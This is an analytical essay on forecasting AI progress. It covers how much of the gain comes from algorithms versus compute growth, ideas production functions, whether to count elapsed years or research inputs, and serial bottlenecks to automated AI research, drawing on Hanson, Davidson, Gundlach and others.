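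The 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues allows a rough version of this test. The median respondent had worked in an area for five years, and the median extrapolation was 19 years, so a typical answer was that the area had covered about a quarter of the distance in that time. For someone who started in 2018, the straight line predicts about 7% of the distance that then remained, and the doubling curve predicts about 42%. The typical answer falls between these and corresponds to an exponent between 0.05 and 0.1. These respondents worked in machine learning, often in its most successful areas, so they probably saw faster progress than people in Hanson's subfields would have. An exponent at the lower end of the range is therefore easier to defend than the doubling in the worked example.

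## Separating algorithmic progress from growth in compute

A forecaster who uses effective compute needs to know how fast algorithms improve and whether they would keep improving if compute stopped growing. Researchers have estimated the rate of improvement, with wide margins of error. They can only infer whether it would continue without growth in compute, because compute grew throughout the years with good data.

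### How to measure an efficiency gain

The most direct way to measure an efficiency gain is to run an old method and a new one until they reach the same score and compare how much compute each needed. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown did this for image recognition. They found that by 2019 researchers could match AlexNet, the leading program of 2012, with 44 times less training compute, which means the compute needed halved about every 15 months.

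Rerunning hundreds of old systems would be very expensive, so most estimates come from published results. Researchers estimate statistically how much of the improvement came from more compute and data, and attribute the rest to algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues compare this to how economists measure productivity, as the growth that measured inputs do not explain. The remainder also includes anything else that improved at the same time, such as the quality of the training text.

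### Two accounts of where the gains come from

On one account, algorithms improve as researchers build on each other's ideas over time, and this progress would have been about as fast even if computers had not improved.

In Robin Hanson's account, better hardware lets people try more of the ideas they already have. In a later addition to *Why Does Hardware Grow Like Algorithms?*, he suggested that hardware could also improve algorithms by making known methods practical. People may already know of better methods that do not work on small computers because their overhead is too high for small problems. Larger computers could make these methods useful without anyone having a new idea. For example, suppose an old method takes *n*² steps to solve a problem of size *n*, and a new one takes 1,000*n*. At size 100 the new method is ten times slower, at size 1,000 the two are equally fast, and at size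 one million the new method is 1,000 times faster.

In Hanson's first mechanism, more compute allows more experiments, which can turn up ideas that help at any scale. In the second, larger computers make existing ideas more valuable. A freeze in compute would slow progress in both cases.

Hanson used his theory to predict that parallel algorithms would keep improving while serial ones improved more slowly, because hardware that performs many steps at once was still improving quickly and hardware that performs them one after another was not. Transformers have largely replaced LSTMs, which arguably fits this prediction, since an LSTM reads a passage word by word and a transformer can process all the words together during training. Hanson also concluded that governments should subsidise hardware research rather than algorithm research, because better algorithms would follow better hardware a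 little later anyway.

### Evidence from before language models

Hanson's post quotes several older comparisons of hardware and software gains. Over 15 years, computers became 43 million times faster at solving one production-planning task, with a factor of about 1,000 from faster processors and 43,000 from better algorithms. Over 30 years, hardware sped up simulations of many bodies attracting one another by seven orders of magnitude, and software sped them up by another ten.

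Katja Grace's 2013 study of algorithmic progress in six domains found a more even split between hardware and software. A draft that Hanson quotes attributes to hardware roughly half of the progress in chess programs over four decades and in Go programs over three, though the chess estimates were very noisy. About half of the gains in physics simulations also came from hardware, but Grace had selected those simulations because their software was known to have improved.

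Fichte, Hecher and Szeider later tested the split more directly by running new programs on old computers and old programs on new ones. The programs solve satisfiability problems, a kind of logic puzzle. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) reports that the 2019 programs on 1999 hardware solved about as many problems as the early programs did on 2019 hardware. This suggests that two decades of progress in algorithms and in hardware improved performance on these problems by about the same amount.

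An even split between hardware and algorithmic gains does not show whether faster computers led to the better algorithms. Some evidence suggests that faster computers alone are not enough. Sherry and Thompson studied more than 100 families of algorithms and found that many barely improved, while 30–43% improved faster than hardware on problems of size one million. Researchers in all these fields could buy the same computers. The variation suggests that faster computers help only where there are better ideas to find, although some algorithms may have stagnated because they were already close to the best possible.

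### The 22,000-fold estimate

Ho and colleagues made the best-known estimate for language models. They collected results for more than 400 models, of which 231 had enough information to use, published between 2012 and 2023. Each had been scored on how well it predicted text from Wikipedia or a standard collection called the Penn Treebank. In simplified notation, they fitted this equation:

$$L = \frac{P}{N^{p}}\,e^{-at} + \frac{Q}{D^{q}}\,e^{-bt}$$

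*L* is the model's prediction error, *N* is its size, *D* is the amount of training text, *t* is the time in years, and the other letters are constants. Error falls as models and datasets grow. The two exponential terms represent algorithmic progress, which reduces error over time even if size and data stay the same. Training compute is roughly proportional to *N* times *D*, so the two rates of improvement combine into one for compute. The compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months.

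The estimated trend implies a 22,000-fold gain from algorithmic progress between 2014 and 2023, or about threefold a year, while actual compute grew about a million-fold. Ho and colleagues call the 22,000-fold figure a naive extrapolation, and report that no pair of models in their data shows a gain of even 10,000-fold. Such a pair would be hard to find, because nobody had trained the early designs with enough compute to match the later ones.

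Their equation also assumes that small and large projects gain equally each year, because its exponential terms depend only on the date, and this is the point on which the two accounts disagree. Ho and colleagues tested versions in which the benefit of scale itself changed over time, and these predicted the data almost as well. They also warn that better algorithms and larger models arrived together, which makes their effects hard to separate. Parker Whitfill later argued that correcting for this could reduce the estimate by about a factor of ten.

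Newer estimates are mostly higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* finds somewhat faster progress than Ho and colleagues did. Cunningham and colleagues list two estimates, 3.5-fold and tenfold a year, that also cover improvements made after the main training run.

### Looking for the gain in experiments

Gundlach and colleagues tried to find out which inventions produced the 22,000-fold gain. They began with ablations, experiments that remove or replace one part of a system to measure its contribution. They took a small modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters (the numbers a model learns), replaced one component with an older version, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same error.

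| Newer choice | Older choice | Gain in efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaling signals before each layer | Rescaling them after each layer | 1.87-fold |
| AdamW, a rule for updating parameters | SGD, a simpler rule | 1.67-fold |
| Rotary encoding of word order | Sinusoidal encoding | 1.44-fold |
| SwiGLU activation function | GeLU activation function | 1.17-fold |
| Cosine schedule for the size of updates | Other common schedules | under 1.05-fold |

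None of these changes doubled efficiency, and together they achieved less than their separate gains would suggest. Multiplying the individual estimates, including the change from LSTM to transformer, predicts a 21.7-fold gain, but the measured gain was 7.9-fold. When the experimenters reversed only four changes made since 2017, the same method predicted a 3.55-fold difference and they measured 1.33-fold. They explain the gap by saying that parts work best with others from the same period. A Model T engine would perform worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T, so swapping one part exaggerates how much that part improved.

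Published estimates put the gains at perhaps twofold from mixture-of-experts designs (which use only part of the network for each word), threefold from better data, and 1.6-fold from better ways of splitting text into units. Multiplying these by 7.9 gives a combined gain of about 76-fold, which leaves a factor of about 290 unexplained.

Most of the missing gain appeared when Gundlach and colleagues varied the scale. They trained transformers and LSTMs of many sizes and fitted a power law to each. After subtracting the error that no model can avoid, the transformer's error fell in proportion to *C*^−0.093 and the LSTM's to *C*^−0.067, where *C* is training compute. To match a transformer, an LSTM therefore needs compute proportional to

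$$C_{\text{transformer}}^{\,0.093/0.067} \approx C_{\text{transformer}}^{\,1.39}$$

The transformer's advantage grows with compute *C* as *C*^0.39, or about 2.4-fold for each tenfold increase. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that it was 77-fold at 2017 training budgets and would have been 352-fold for an early transformer at a 2023 budget of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP. The modern and early transformers had almost the same exponent, so the smaller changes since 2017 gave about the same benefit at every scale tested.

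The other scale-dependent change was in how developers divide compute between a larger model and more training text. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues recommended using most extra compute to make models larger. The 2022 Chinchilla study showed that model size and data should grow in equal proportion. Gundlach and colleagues calculated that switching to the later rule improved compute efficiency 3.7-fold at the 2023 compute budget. This assumes that developers had followed the earlier rule, which is unclear for many models.

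Together, these two changes produce a gain of about 1,300-fold, and everything else in the reconstruction multiplies that by about 2.6, for a total of 3,360-fold. Because the gains multiply, their shares are best measured on a logarithmic scale, where the two changes account for 3.1 of the 3.5 orders of magnitude, or 88%. At 10^16 FLOP, by contrast, the total gain may be only about 20-fold, which is less than the 32-fold gain from ten years of hardware progress at one doubling every two years.

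The reconstruction falls short of the 22,000-fold estimate by a factor of 6.5, but the periods differ. Gundlach and colleagues treat both figures as covering 2012 to 2023, while the original extrapolation begins in 2014. Comparing yearly rates avoids this problem, and gives 2.1-fold a year for the reconstruction and about threefold for the original estimate.

The yearly rate also depends on which older method is used for comparison. Suppose developers train ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers and change nothing else. Their efficiency appears to rise 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but it stays at twice that of ordinary transformers, which is a growth rate of zero. A forecaster who extends the first rate might expect next year's algorithms to be 63% more efficient, even though developers are not changing the algorithm.

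These results support Hanson's second mechanism better than his first. The transformer was a single insight from 2017 that became more valuable as compute grew, and in a statistical trend this looks like a steady supply of new insights. Someone still had to invent it, though, because more compute would not have turned an LSTM into a transformer.

### Extrapolating from very small models

The largest model in these experiments had 29 million parameters and used about 2 × 10^17 FLOP. The 2023 budget is about 65,000 times larger, so a small error in an exponent becomes a large error in the result. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, keeping the measured performance at 10^16 FLOP fixed, the total gain ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. Scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gain in logarithmic terms, so the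 finding that scale matters is more secure than the figure of 3,360.

The LSTM's exponent may also understate how well LSTMs can scale. Researchers spent years learning how to scale transformers but very little time scaling LSTMs, so better settings for LSTMs might narrow the gap. The experiments used one dataset and did not test improvements in data, which some researchers consider the main source of progress.

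Other evidence suggests that scale may matter even more. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites work in which mixture-of-experts designs give a 7-fold gain at 10^22 FLOP or a 20-fold gain at 10^20, and the gain grows with compute. The reconstruction gives them a constant twofold gain. Forethought also expects reinforcement learning to depend on scale, because training can only reward a model that sometimes succeeds. Nobody has measured this dependence as carefully as the transformer's, and the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues cover no inventions after 2023.

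### An equation for the supply of ideas

Scale dependence concerns the size of a training run. Hanson's first mechanism, in which compute pays for experiments, needs a different model. Economists use an ideas production function, which *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* applies to AI in this form:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{1-\beta}E^{\lambda}$$

- *A* is algorithmic efficiency, the number by which better methods multiply compute, and *dA/dt* is how fast it rises.
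- *E* is the compute that researchers spend on experiments.
- *λ* (lambda) measures how much extra experiments help. If it is 1, doubling *E* doubles the rate of discovery. It is lower if experiments run side by side partly duplicate each other.
- *β* (beta) measures how much harder it becomes to find the next percentage improvement as *A* rises.

Dividing both sides by *A* gives the proportional growth rate of algorithms, *g_A*, where *k* is a constant:

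$$g_A = kA^{-\beta}E^{\lambda}$$

Taking logarithms and differentiating shows how this growth rate changes when experimental compute grows at a rate *g_E*:

$$\frac{1}{g_A}\frac{dg_A}{dt} = \lambda g_E - \beta g_A$$

If algorithms are improving faster than (*λ*/*β*)*g_E*, the right-hand side is negative and their growth slows down. If they are improving more slowly than that, it speeds up. It therefore settles where the right-hand side is zero:

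$$g_A = \frac{\lambda}{\beta}\,g_E$$

Algorithmic efficiency then grows at a rate proportional to the growth rate of inputs, so halving the growth rate of experimental compute eventually halves the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency. As long as compute grows as quickly as it has recently, most of this adjustment takes months. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both grown about threefold a year, which implies a ratio *λ*/*β* of about 1.

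If experimental compute stops growing, progress continues but is no longer exponential. Suppose *β* is 1 and algorithmic efficiency is tripling each year when compute stops growing. Efficiency then rises by the same amount each year and is 12 times higher after ten years. If *β* is 0.5, it is 42 times higher after ten years. If the old trend had continued, it would be 59,000 times higher.

The equation can also represent insight that accumulates with time. If *λ* and *β* are both zero, algorithms improve at a constant percentage rate regardless of compute. Both versions fit a period of steady compute growth, and only a change in that growth would distinguish them.

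Leaving researchers out of the equation is a strong assumption. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* makes it partly for simplicity, and acknowledges that the assumption rules out a runaway acceleration driven by AI researchers. Cunningham and colleagues provide some support for giving compute a large role, citing an estimate that 90% of the compute OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. But they also cite an estimate that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of training models, and they describe attempts to measure how well researchers can substitute for compute as inconclusive.

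A variant of the equation replaces *E* with *E*^(1−α)*L*^α, where *L* is researchers' labour and *α* is its weight. The growth rate of algorithms then settles at

$$g_A = \frac{\lambda}{\beta}\left[(1-\alpha)g_E + \alpha g_L\right]$$

Here *g_L* is the growth rate of labour. With equal weights and a ratio *λ*/*β* of 1, a workforce that doubled every year would improve algorithms by about 41% a year even if compute did not grow. If AI can do the work of researchers, the labour term could become much more important.

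The equation treats *A* as the same multiplier at every scale, so it leaves out the effect that Gundlach and colleagues found. If both mechanisms operate, slower growth in compute would hold back algorithmic progress both by limiting experiments and by reducing the benefit of the resulting discoveries.

### Whether research under fixed compute would take another path

Algorithms may favour large scale because researchers expected compute to grow. Cunningham and colleagues, writing in September 2026, suggest this reply to anyone who infers from the experiments that progress would stall without more compute. They accept that the experiments refute the usual assumption that capability depends only on algorithmic efficiency multiplied by training compute, *T*. For an extreme alternative, they consider

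$$\text{capability} = \min(A, T) \times T$$

If *T* is 10, raising *A* from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising *A* further adds nothing until compute grows. If AI progress worked this way, automating research without adding computers would soon stop raising capability.

But researchers choose what to work on, and a laboratory that expects ten times the compute next year has good reason to look for methods that work well at that scale and little reason to perfect small training runs. If compute stopped growing, the incentive would reverse. Cunningham and colleagues point out that academic laboratories, which have less compute, already work on small runs to some extent. They also note that researchers with little compute could not test methods meant for much larger computers, which may be why nobody has discovered such methods in advance.

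The 20-fold gain at 10^16 FLOP is not necessarily a limit, since few of the best-funded researchers were trying to improve training at that scale, but we don't know how much more they would have found. NanoGPT, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, provides limited evidence. Contributors' reports suggest that each 1% improvement in speed takes about $2,500 of human labour. At that price, doubling the speed would cost about $175,000, which is little for a large company. But Cunningham and colleagues report that AI agents working on the same problem found cheap improvements at first, then almost none after a few thousand dollars per run.

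Past algorithmic progress was also slower at fixed compute than the overall trend suggests. Using an earlier version of the Gundlach experiments, Forethought estimates a 21,400-fold gain between 2017 and 2025, when compute was growing, but a 155-fold gain if compute had stayed at 10^18 FLOP. At fixed compute, the doubling time is about 13 months rather than about 7, and almost all the gain comes from the transformer. A forecaster who thinks another invention of that importance is unlikely should expect much slower progress.

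Forethought also sees an argument in the other direction. If each increase in scale makes new kinds of algorithm worthwhile, the computers of the 2030s may allow improvements that nobody could have noticed on those of the 2010s, and the record at 10^18 FLOP would be a poor guide to them. This makes the effects of a pause harder to predict at a high level of compute than at a low one.

### What researchers think would have happened

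Surveys offer a rough check on these models. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers how much progress would have slowed over the previous decade with half as much of each of five inputs. For the cost of computing, this meant a fall about half as large on a logarithmic scale. Respondents thought this smaller fall would have slowed progress the most, and that halving researcher effort or algorithmic progress would have slowed it the least. They still considered all five inputs important, which Grace and colleagues take as evidence against the common view that cheap computing is the main cause of AI progress.

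The survey answers do not cleanly separate the effects of hardware and algorithms, because someone who believes that hardware drives algorithmic progress may count lost algorithmic progress as part of the harm from costlier computing. The 2022 survey may contain an example. Its median respondent expected 60% less progress if hardware costs had fallen 5-fold instead of 20-fold. That fall is 46% smaller on a logarithmic scale, so the loss should have been 46% even if hardware were the only cause and progress were linear in the logarithm of its cost. The higher answer makes sense if progress was concentrated toward the end, or if respondents thought costlier hardware would also have held back other inputs. It could equally be a mistake, since the 2023 survey received suspiciously many answers of exactly 0% and 100%.

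### Counting the same growth twice

Many forecasts multiply a trend in compute by a separate yearly trend in algorithms. Ajeya Cotra's forecast, for example, had the compute requirement fall over time independently of growth in compute. This causes no error while compute keeps growing at its old rate. But if a forecaster expects compute growth to slow and leaves the algorithmic trend unchanged, the forecast will overstate algorithmic progress, because part of that trend was caused by growth in compute.

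The next table shows the size of the error over ten years. It starts from past rates, with training compute growing fivefold a year and algorithms improving threefold a year, and assumes that experimental compute grows as fast as training compute. The last column uses the ideas production function with *β* equal to 1 and *λ* chosen to fit those rates.

| Future growth in compute | Growth in effective compute, algorithms independent | Growth in effective compute, algorithms tied to compute |
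|---|---|---|
| Fivefold a year | 11.8 orders of magnitude | 11.8 orders of magnitude |
| 2.2-fold a year (half as fast on a logarithmic scale) | 8.3 | 6.2 |
| None | 4.8 | 1.1 |

Treating algorithmic progress as independent of compute growth overstates effective compute by slightly more than two orders of magnitude if compute growth halves, and by almost four if compute stops growing. These figures leave out scale dependence, which would increase the overstatement, and growth in researchers' labour, which would reduce it.

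A forecaster can make the same mistake when relating progress to inputs, by fitting the curve to past growth in raw compute and then applying it to projected growth in effective compute. Using raw compute for both steps avoids the error but assumes that algorithms will keep improving with compute as they did before.

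## Deciding whether to count elapsed years or inputs

When inputs grow at a steady rate, counting years and counting inputs give similar forecasts, because every year brings the same percentage increase. The choice matters once the growth rate changes. Training compute has grown much faster since 2010 than in most of the two decades that Hanson's first respondents described, so anyone extrapolating from their answers has to decide whether a recent year counts for more than an earlier one.

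The argument for counting inputs is that most research attempts fail, and ten times the staff and compute allow about ten times as many attempts in a year. Suppose an experiment takes a month and has a 1% chance of finding an improvement. A laboratory that runs ten experiments at once has about a 10% chance of finding at least one improvement each month, while one that runs a hundred has about a 63% chance, a difference that counting only elapsed time would miss.

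The argument for counting elapsed time is that added inputs cannot shorten serial steps, such as waiting for a long training run. Many ideas also make sense only after someone has worked out an earlier one. In the next table, the laboratory needs twelve improvements, each building on the one before.

| Experiments at once | Average time to one improvement | Average time to twelve |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.5 months | 10.5 years |
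| 100 | 1.6 months | 19 months |
| 1,000 | 1 month | 12 months |

Going from ten experiments to a hundred saves almost nine years, but going from a hundred to a thousand saves only seven months. Further increases save no time, because the twelve one-month steps still take a year. So whether inputs or time matter more can depend on how much a field already spends.

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, argue that researchers are important because they think AI progress would slow dramatically if today's researchers were ten times fewer or ten times slower. *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* similarly imagines a company with as much total compute as a real laboratory but fewer researchers and less time. It argues that anyone who expects this company to make much less progress should expect a laboratory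 with many fast automated researchers to make much more. But increasing an input may not help as much as an equivalent cut would hurt. In the table, a laboratory with a hundred experiments would lose almost nine years by cutting them to ten and gain only seven months by raising them to a thousand.

### How much the choice changes a forecast

*Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (Davidson, 2021) makes the same forecast in three units. Davidson defines AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any person, at no greater cost. He imagines a forecaster who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began, and has since learned only how fast the field's inputs grew and that nobody has built AGI.

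Davidson treats research as a series of trials, each with the same unknown chance of success. Laplace's rule of succession, an old formula for such cases, puts the chance of success after *n* failures at 1/(*n* + 2). As Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) points out, that rule would have given the researchers of 1956 even odds of building AGI in their first year and a 91% chance within ten years. Davidson instead sets a much lower first-trial probability, 1/*N*, after considering how often other ambitious technologies have succeeded. His central value for a calendar year is 1 in 300. Each failure then lowers the chance a little:

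$$\text{chance that the next trial succeeds} = \frac{1}{N+n}$$

If the chance starts at 1 in 100, for example, a hundred failures reduce it to 1 in 200. (A forecaster with more confidence in the starting value would reduce it less, perhaps to 1 in 110.) Multiplying the chances of failure over the next *m* trials and subtracting the result from 1 gives

$$\text{chance of success within } m \text{ trials} = \frac{m}{N+n+m-1}$$

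Between 1956 and 2020, 64 years passed without AGI, and the end of 2036 is 16 years later. The chance of AGI by then is therefore 16 / (300 + 64 + 15), or about 4%. The 64 years without AGI lower the yearly chance only slightly, from 1 in 300 to 1 in 364.

When Davidson counts researcher-years, a trial is a 1% increase in the total so far. He uses percentages because nobody knows even the order of magnitude of the effort that AGI requires. Going from 1,000 researcher-years to 2,000 then counts for as much as going from one million to two million. He also derives this choice from an ideas production function whose only input is researchers:

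$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta L A^{\varphi}$$

*A* is the level of technology, *L* is the number of researchers, and *δ* and *φ* are constants, with *φ* below 1. Solving the equation makes *A* roughly proportional to *R*^(1/(1−φ)), where *R* is the total researcher-years so far. Each 1% increase in *R* therefore raises technology by a fixed percentage, however large *R* already is. Davidson assumes that equal percentage gains in technology have equal chances of producing AGI.

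He then chooses a first-trial probability for the new unit that leaves the 4% forecast unchanged for a field whose researcher-years grow 4.3% a year, the average for American research from 1930 to 2014. He estimates that researcher-years in AI have grown 11% a year, so each calendar year of AI research contains about 2.5 years' worth of typical research growth.

For compute, a trial is a 1% increase in the largest amount of compute anyone has used to develop an AI system. Davidson treats five doublings of compute as equal to one doubling of researcher-years in his central case. He assumes that compute will become 100 times cheaper between 2020 and 2036 and considers two levels of spending. The table converts all the trials into years of typical research growth and applies the formula above.

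| What the forecaster counts | Failures by 2020 | Trials from 2021 to 2036 | Chance of AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar years | 64 | 16 | 4% |
| Researcher-years | 159 | 40 | 8% |
| Compute, largest run costs $100 million by 2036 | 193 | 37 | 7% |
| Compute, largest run costs $100 billion by 2036 | 193 | 69 | 12% |

Counting researcher-years gives 2.5 times as many trials but not quite twice the probability, because it also adds failures to the past.

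Davidson's central estimate for compute is 15%, higher than either figure in the table, mainly because he gives half the weight to a late start, which ignores failures from the years when computers were too weak for AGI to be plausible. In one version, trials begin at 10^21 FLOP, roughly enough to run a brain-sized system for two weeks, and AGI has even odds of arriving by the time a training run uses as much compute as evolution did, 10^41 FLOP. GPT-3's training used 2.5 orders of magnitude more compute than the starting point. If compute grows by another 3.3 orders of magnitude by 2036, as it does at the lower level of spending, the probability of AGI by then is 3.3 / (20 + 2.5 + 3.3), or 13%.

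The rise from 4% to 15% therefore overstates the effect of switching from years to compute. With a 1956 start for both, the switch raises the chance from 4% to about 10%. The first-trial probability matters even more, since increasing it from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 raises the calendar-year forecast from 1.5% to 9%.

A fixed order of discoveries isn't enough to justify counting elapsed years instead of inputs, even if it meant that early trials had no real chance of producing AGI. Davidson tested models in which researchers must complete several tasks in order. These models give a much lower chance of success in the first decades, but after 20 to 50 years of research their estimates stay within a factor of two of the simpler model's, because the forecaster doesn't know how many tasks remain. More inputs could also move researchers through the sequence faster, unless each task has a minimum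 duration.

### Diminishing returns to researchers

Hanson doubts that progress grows in proportion to the number of researchers. He reports that where people have measured the relationship, progress seems to grow more like the square root of that number. A hundred times as many researchers would then produce ten times the progress.

He supports this with an argument about national economies. Formal researchers are a tiny fraction of the workforce, so if progress rose in proportion to their number, countries would be spending far too little on research, and those that spent more should grow much faster. Hanson sees little relation between research spending and growth, though he accepts that studies vary and that the effect could be modest. This is weak evidence about the effect of research worldwide, because a country that spends little on research may still grow quickly by adopting other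 countries' discoveries.

Hanson also uses the square root in his reply to the claim that a million fast ems could do three centuries of AI research in a tenth of a second. He objects to the assumption that every em would be 100 times as good as an average researcher. Some people publish far more than others, but he thinks this partly reflects which problems they happened to work on, and that their copies would do less well in other areas. He adds that most innovation comes from outside formal research and that fields depend on each other's advances, so adding many researchers to one field would leave much of the process unchanged.

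The square root helps this reply less than it might seem. The claim assumes a speed-up of 100 billion, whose square root is about 316,000, and at that rate three centuries of research take eight hours. On this point alone, Hanson's critics would still be right that ordinary AI would follow ems within hours. If the square root applies only to the number and quality of researchers, and speed counts in full, the time falls to 30 seconds. The reply therefore depends mainly on Hanson's argument about the cost of fast ems.

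Davidson notes that adding diminishing returns to his model would not change his results. If progress in AI research grows only with the square root of inputs, so does progress in the typical field he compares AI with, and AI's faster growth therefore still counts for 2.5 times as much.

Newer estimates of the exponent are much higher than the 0.5 (a square root) that Hanson uses. Chan and colleagues use an ideas production function in which progress rises with research labour to the power *λ*. They get *λ* = 1.40 by averaging Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill's estimates for three areas of AI research. They also calculate that, once AI reaches expert level at today's running costs, one leading company's compute could support the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, whereas such companies now employ thousands. With 1,000 times as many researchers, an exponent of 0.5 gives 32 times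 the progress and 1.40 gives about 16,000 times.

The higher exponent is hard to take literally, because it means doubling the number of researchers more than doubles progress. Chan and colleagues warn that compute also grew quickly in those years, so the estimates may credit research labour with gains that came from compute. The estimates also measure labour by counting paper authors. Nobody has tested such models on very large increases in labour. A forecaster who expects AI to supply millions of researchers should try several exponents, including some below 1.

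### Steps that no input can shorten

Serial time, which extra inputs cannot shorten, limits how much research can speed up. If speed simply grew with the square root of the number of researchers, there would be no such limit, since enough extra researchers could produce any speed-up. Suppose a research cycle takes ten weeks, two of which go to a training run that nobody can shorten. Ten times the inputs might cut the other eight weeks to 0.8, for a cycle of 2.8 weeks. Unlimited inputs would still leave two weeks, so research could never go more than five times as fast.

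This is Amdahl's law, which computer scientists use to calculate how much a program gains from extra processors. If a share *s* of the work has a fixed duration and the rest goes *k* times as fast, then

$$\text{overall speed-up} = \frac{1}{s + \frac{1-s}{k}}$$

| Inputs multiplied by | Progress in proportion to inputs | Progress with the square root | One fifth of the cycle fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
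| 10 | 10 | 3.2 | 3.6 |
| 100 | 100 | 10 | 4.8 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 100 | 5.0 |
| 100 billion | 100 billion | 316,000 | 5.0 |

For a tenfold increase, the square root and the fixed fifth give similar answers. For very large increases, the fixed fifth matters far more.

Fixed steps also limit how far faster input growth can shorten Hanson's estimates. If they take up a fifth of each cycle, the 380 years implied by an answer of 5% could not fall below 76. A forecaster who thinks extra inputs could cut the 380 years to 15 must believe either that fixed steps take up less than 4% of each cycle or that later cycles achieve more than earlier ones.

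That exception matters because the law limits the time per cycle, not the number of cycles. *Couldn't the Amdahl's Law argument work in the opposite direction*, an online discussion of the law, accepts that the slowest step can hold back a complex process but notes that choosing experiments very well could make up for some of the delay. A researcher who picks the right experiment first does not have to wait for the wrong ones to finish.

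AI 2027 is a 2025 scenario in which AI systems take over AI research. According to *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, the scenario's forecasters estimated how long each milestone would take without help from AI or extra compute, and then estimated how much AI would speed up the work. But one multiplier may not apply to the slowest step. The milestones require AI to outperform people at every research task, so no task should hold up the work because AI does it badly. A training run can still take months, though, however capable the researchers are.

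The share of fixed time can change. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) gives the example of a factory that makes robots. No number of engineers could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test improvements over several rounds. An accurate simulator of the production line would let them test many changes at once. Trammell calls such tools parallelization technology and argues that progress depends on whichever is scarcer, research inputs or the means of using them in parallel.

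Trammell distinguishes three outcomes once AI automates research. If these tools improve at least as fast as research inputs grow, progress accelerates as the usual models predict. If they improve more slowly than inputs but faster than technology in general, progress still accelerates, but less quickly. If they improve only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once without making it rise indefinitely. He thinks a shortage of inputs has usually been the tighter limit, which supports counting inputs for past progress but is weaker evidence about a future with millions of automated researchers.

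### Faster thought or more minds

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, agrees with Hanson that adding researchers achieves little, but he draws a different conclusion about machines. He describes time, as an economic resource, as the ability of events to happen one after another. Nobody could have invented the jet plane at the same time as the internal combustion engine. Intel could have doubled its research staff, with some difficulty, but it did not do so to bring out chips twice as fast. Yudkowsky infers that the company expected its most valuable discoveries to depend on earlier ones. (Carl Shulman, commenting on a draft, suggested that Intel might also have been waiting for discoveries made elsewhere.)

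Yudkowsky's impression is that science changed the world no more between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970, although the later period had far more scientists. He concludes that an extra decade is worth much more than extra people. He admits that he is judging many fields from a distance. Another explanation is that the problems became harder at about the rate that scientists joined.

Even if he is right, forecasters should not necessarily count calendar years. A decade may be valuable because it contains ten years of consecutive thinking, which a mind that thinks ten times as fast could do in one year. Human brains have little room to speed up in this way, because neurons fire at most about 100 times a second, so anything a person does in one second involves at most about 100 steps in a row. Yudkowsky calculates that a 2013 processor could carry out about 10^14 steps in a row in a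 day. By comparison, a conversation lasting 150,000 years without a break would contain only about 10^12 statements, though a statement involves far more than one processor step.

The strongest objection to using Hanson's square root for ems or AI is that it describes the effect of adding more human minds, all of which think at about the same speed, and provides no evidence about the effect of making each mind think faster. Yudkowsky himself doubts that faster hardware will be a key factor once AI starts improving itself. He expects better algorithms to matter more, partly because they could reduce the number of consecutive steps a thought requires.

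He also suspects that science scales badly because of human institutions. People spend years learning what others already know, and they share ideas through speech instead of copying them directly. His example is a 1999 chess match in which Garry Kasparov beat a team that chose each move by internet vote, typically with about 5,000 people voting. AI players could have copied the best player's skill to the whole team. The match is weaker evidence than it appears, because Kasparov was reading his opponents' online discussions. But if the general point is correct, extra AI researchers would help more than extra human researchers have.

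Faster thinking speeds up research only when thinking is the slowest part. Yudkowsky points out that most laboratories close at night, which suggests that their researchers are limited more by their thinking than by their equipment. Astronomers, by contrast, schedule every minute on a large telescope, so thinking twice as fast would do little to speed up their work. Large training runs are more like astronomy, because the computers run through the night and researchers compete for time on them.

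### Views from 2025 and 2026

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Compute came up as a possible limit on automated AI research in 11 interviews, and data in 5. One researcher at a leading company called human time a very important constraint, but expected it to disappear once models could judge their own answers well enough to improve without people. These answers favour counting inputs over counting elapsed years, though the interviewees were not a random sample and only 25 of the 182 people invited took part.

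If compute is the scarce input, extra researchers may not help much. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimated how easily research labour can replace compute and found that the answer depends on how large the experiments must be. Extra labour achieves little without more compute if researchers must test ideas at nearly the scale of the largest models, but it can do much more if small experiments are informative enough. The estimate uses few data points and does not settle which case applies.

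A 2025 pilot survey by METR and the Forecasting Research Institute questioned eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters, who have excellent records on other questions. Both groups estimated the chance that effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median estimate was 20% among the experts and 8% among the superforecasters. When they assumed that AI could beat human researchers at open-ended, month-long projects, the medians were 20.5% and 18%. Both groups apparently expected something other than a shortage of skilled labour to limit progress, although the 2029 deadline also left little time. But the experts thought a threefold speed-up more likely than not if a panel agreed that AI could replace human researchers.

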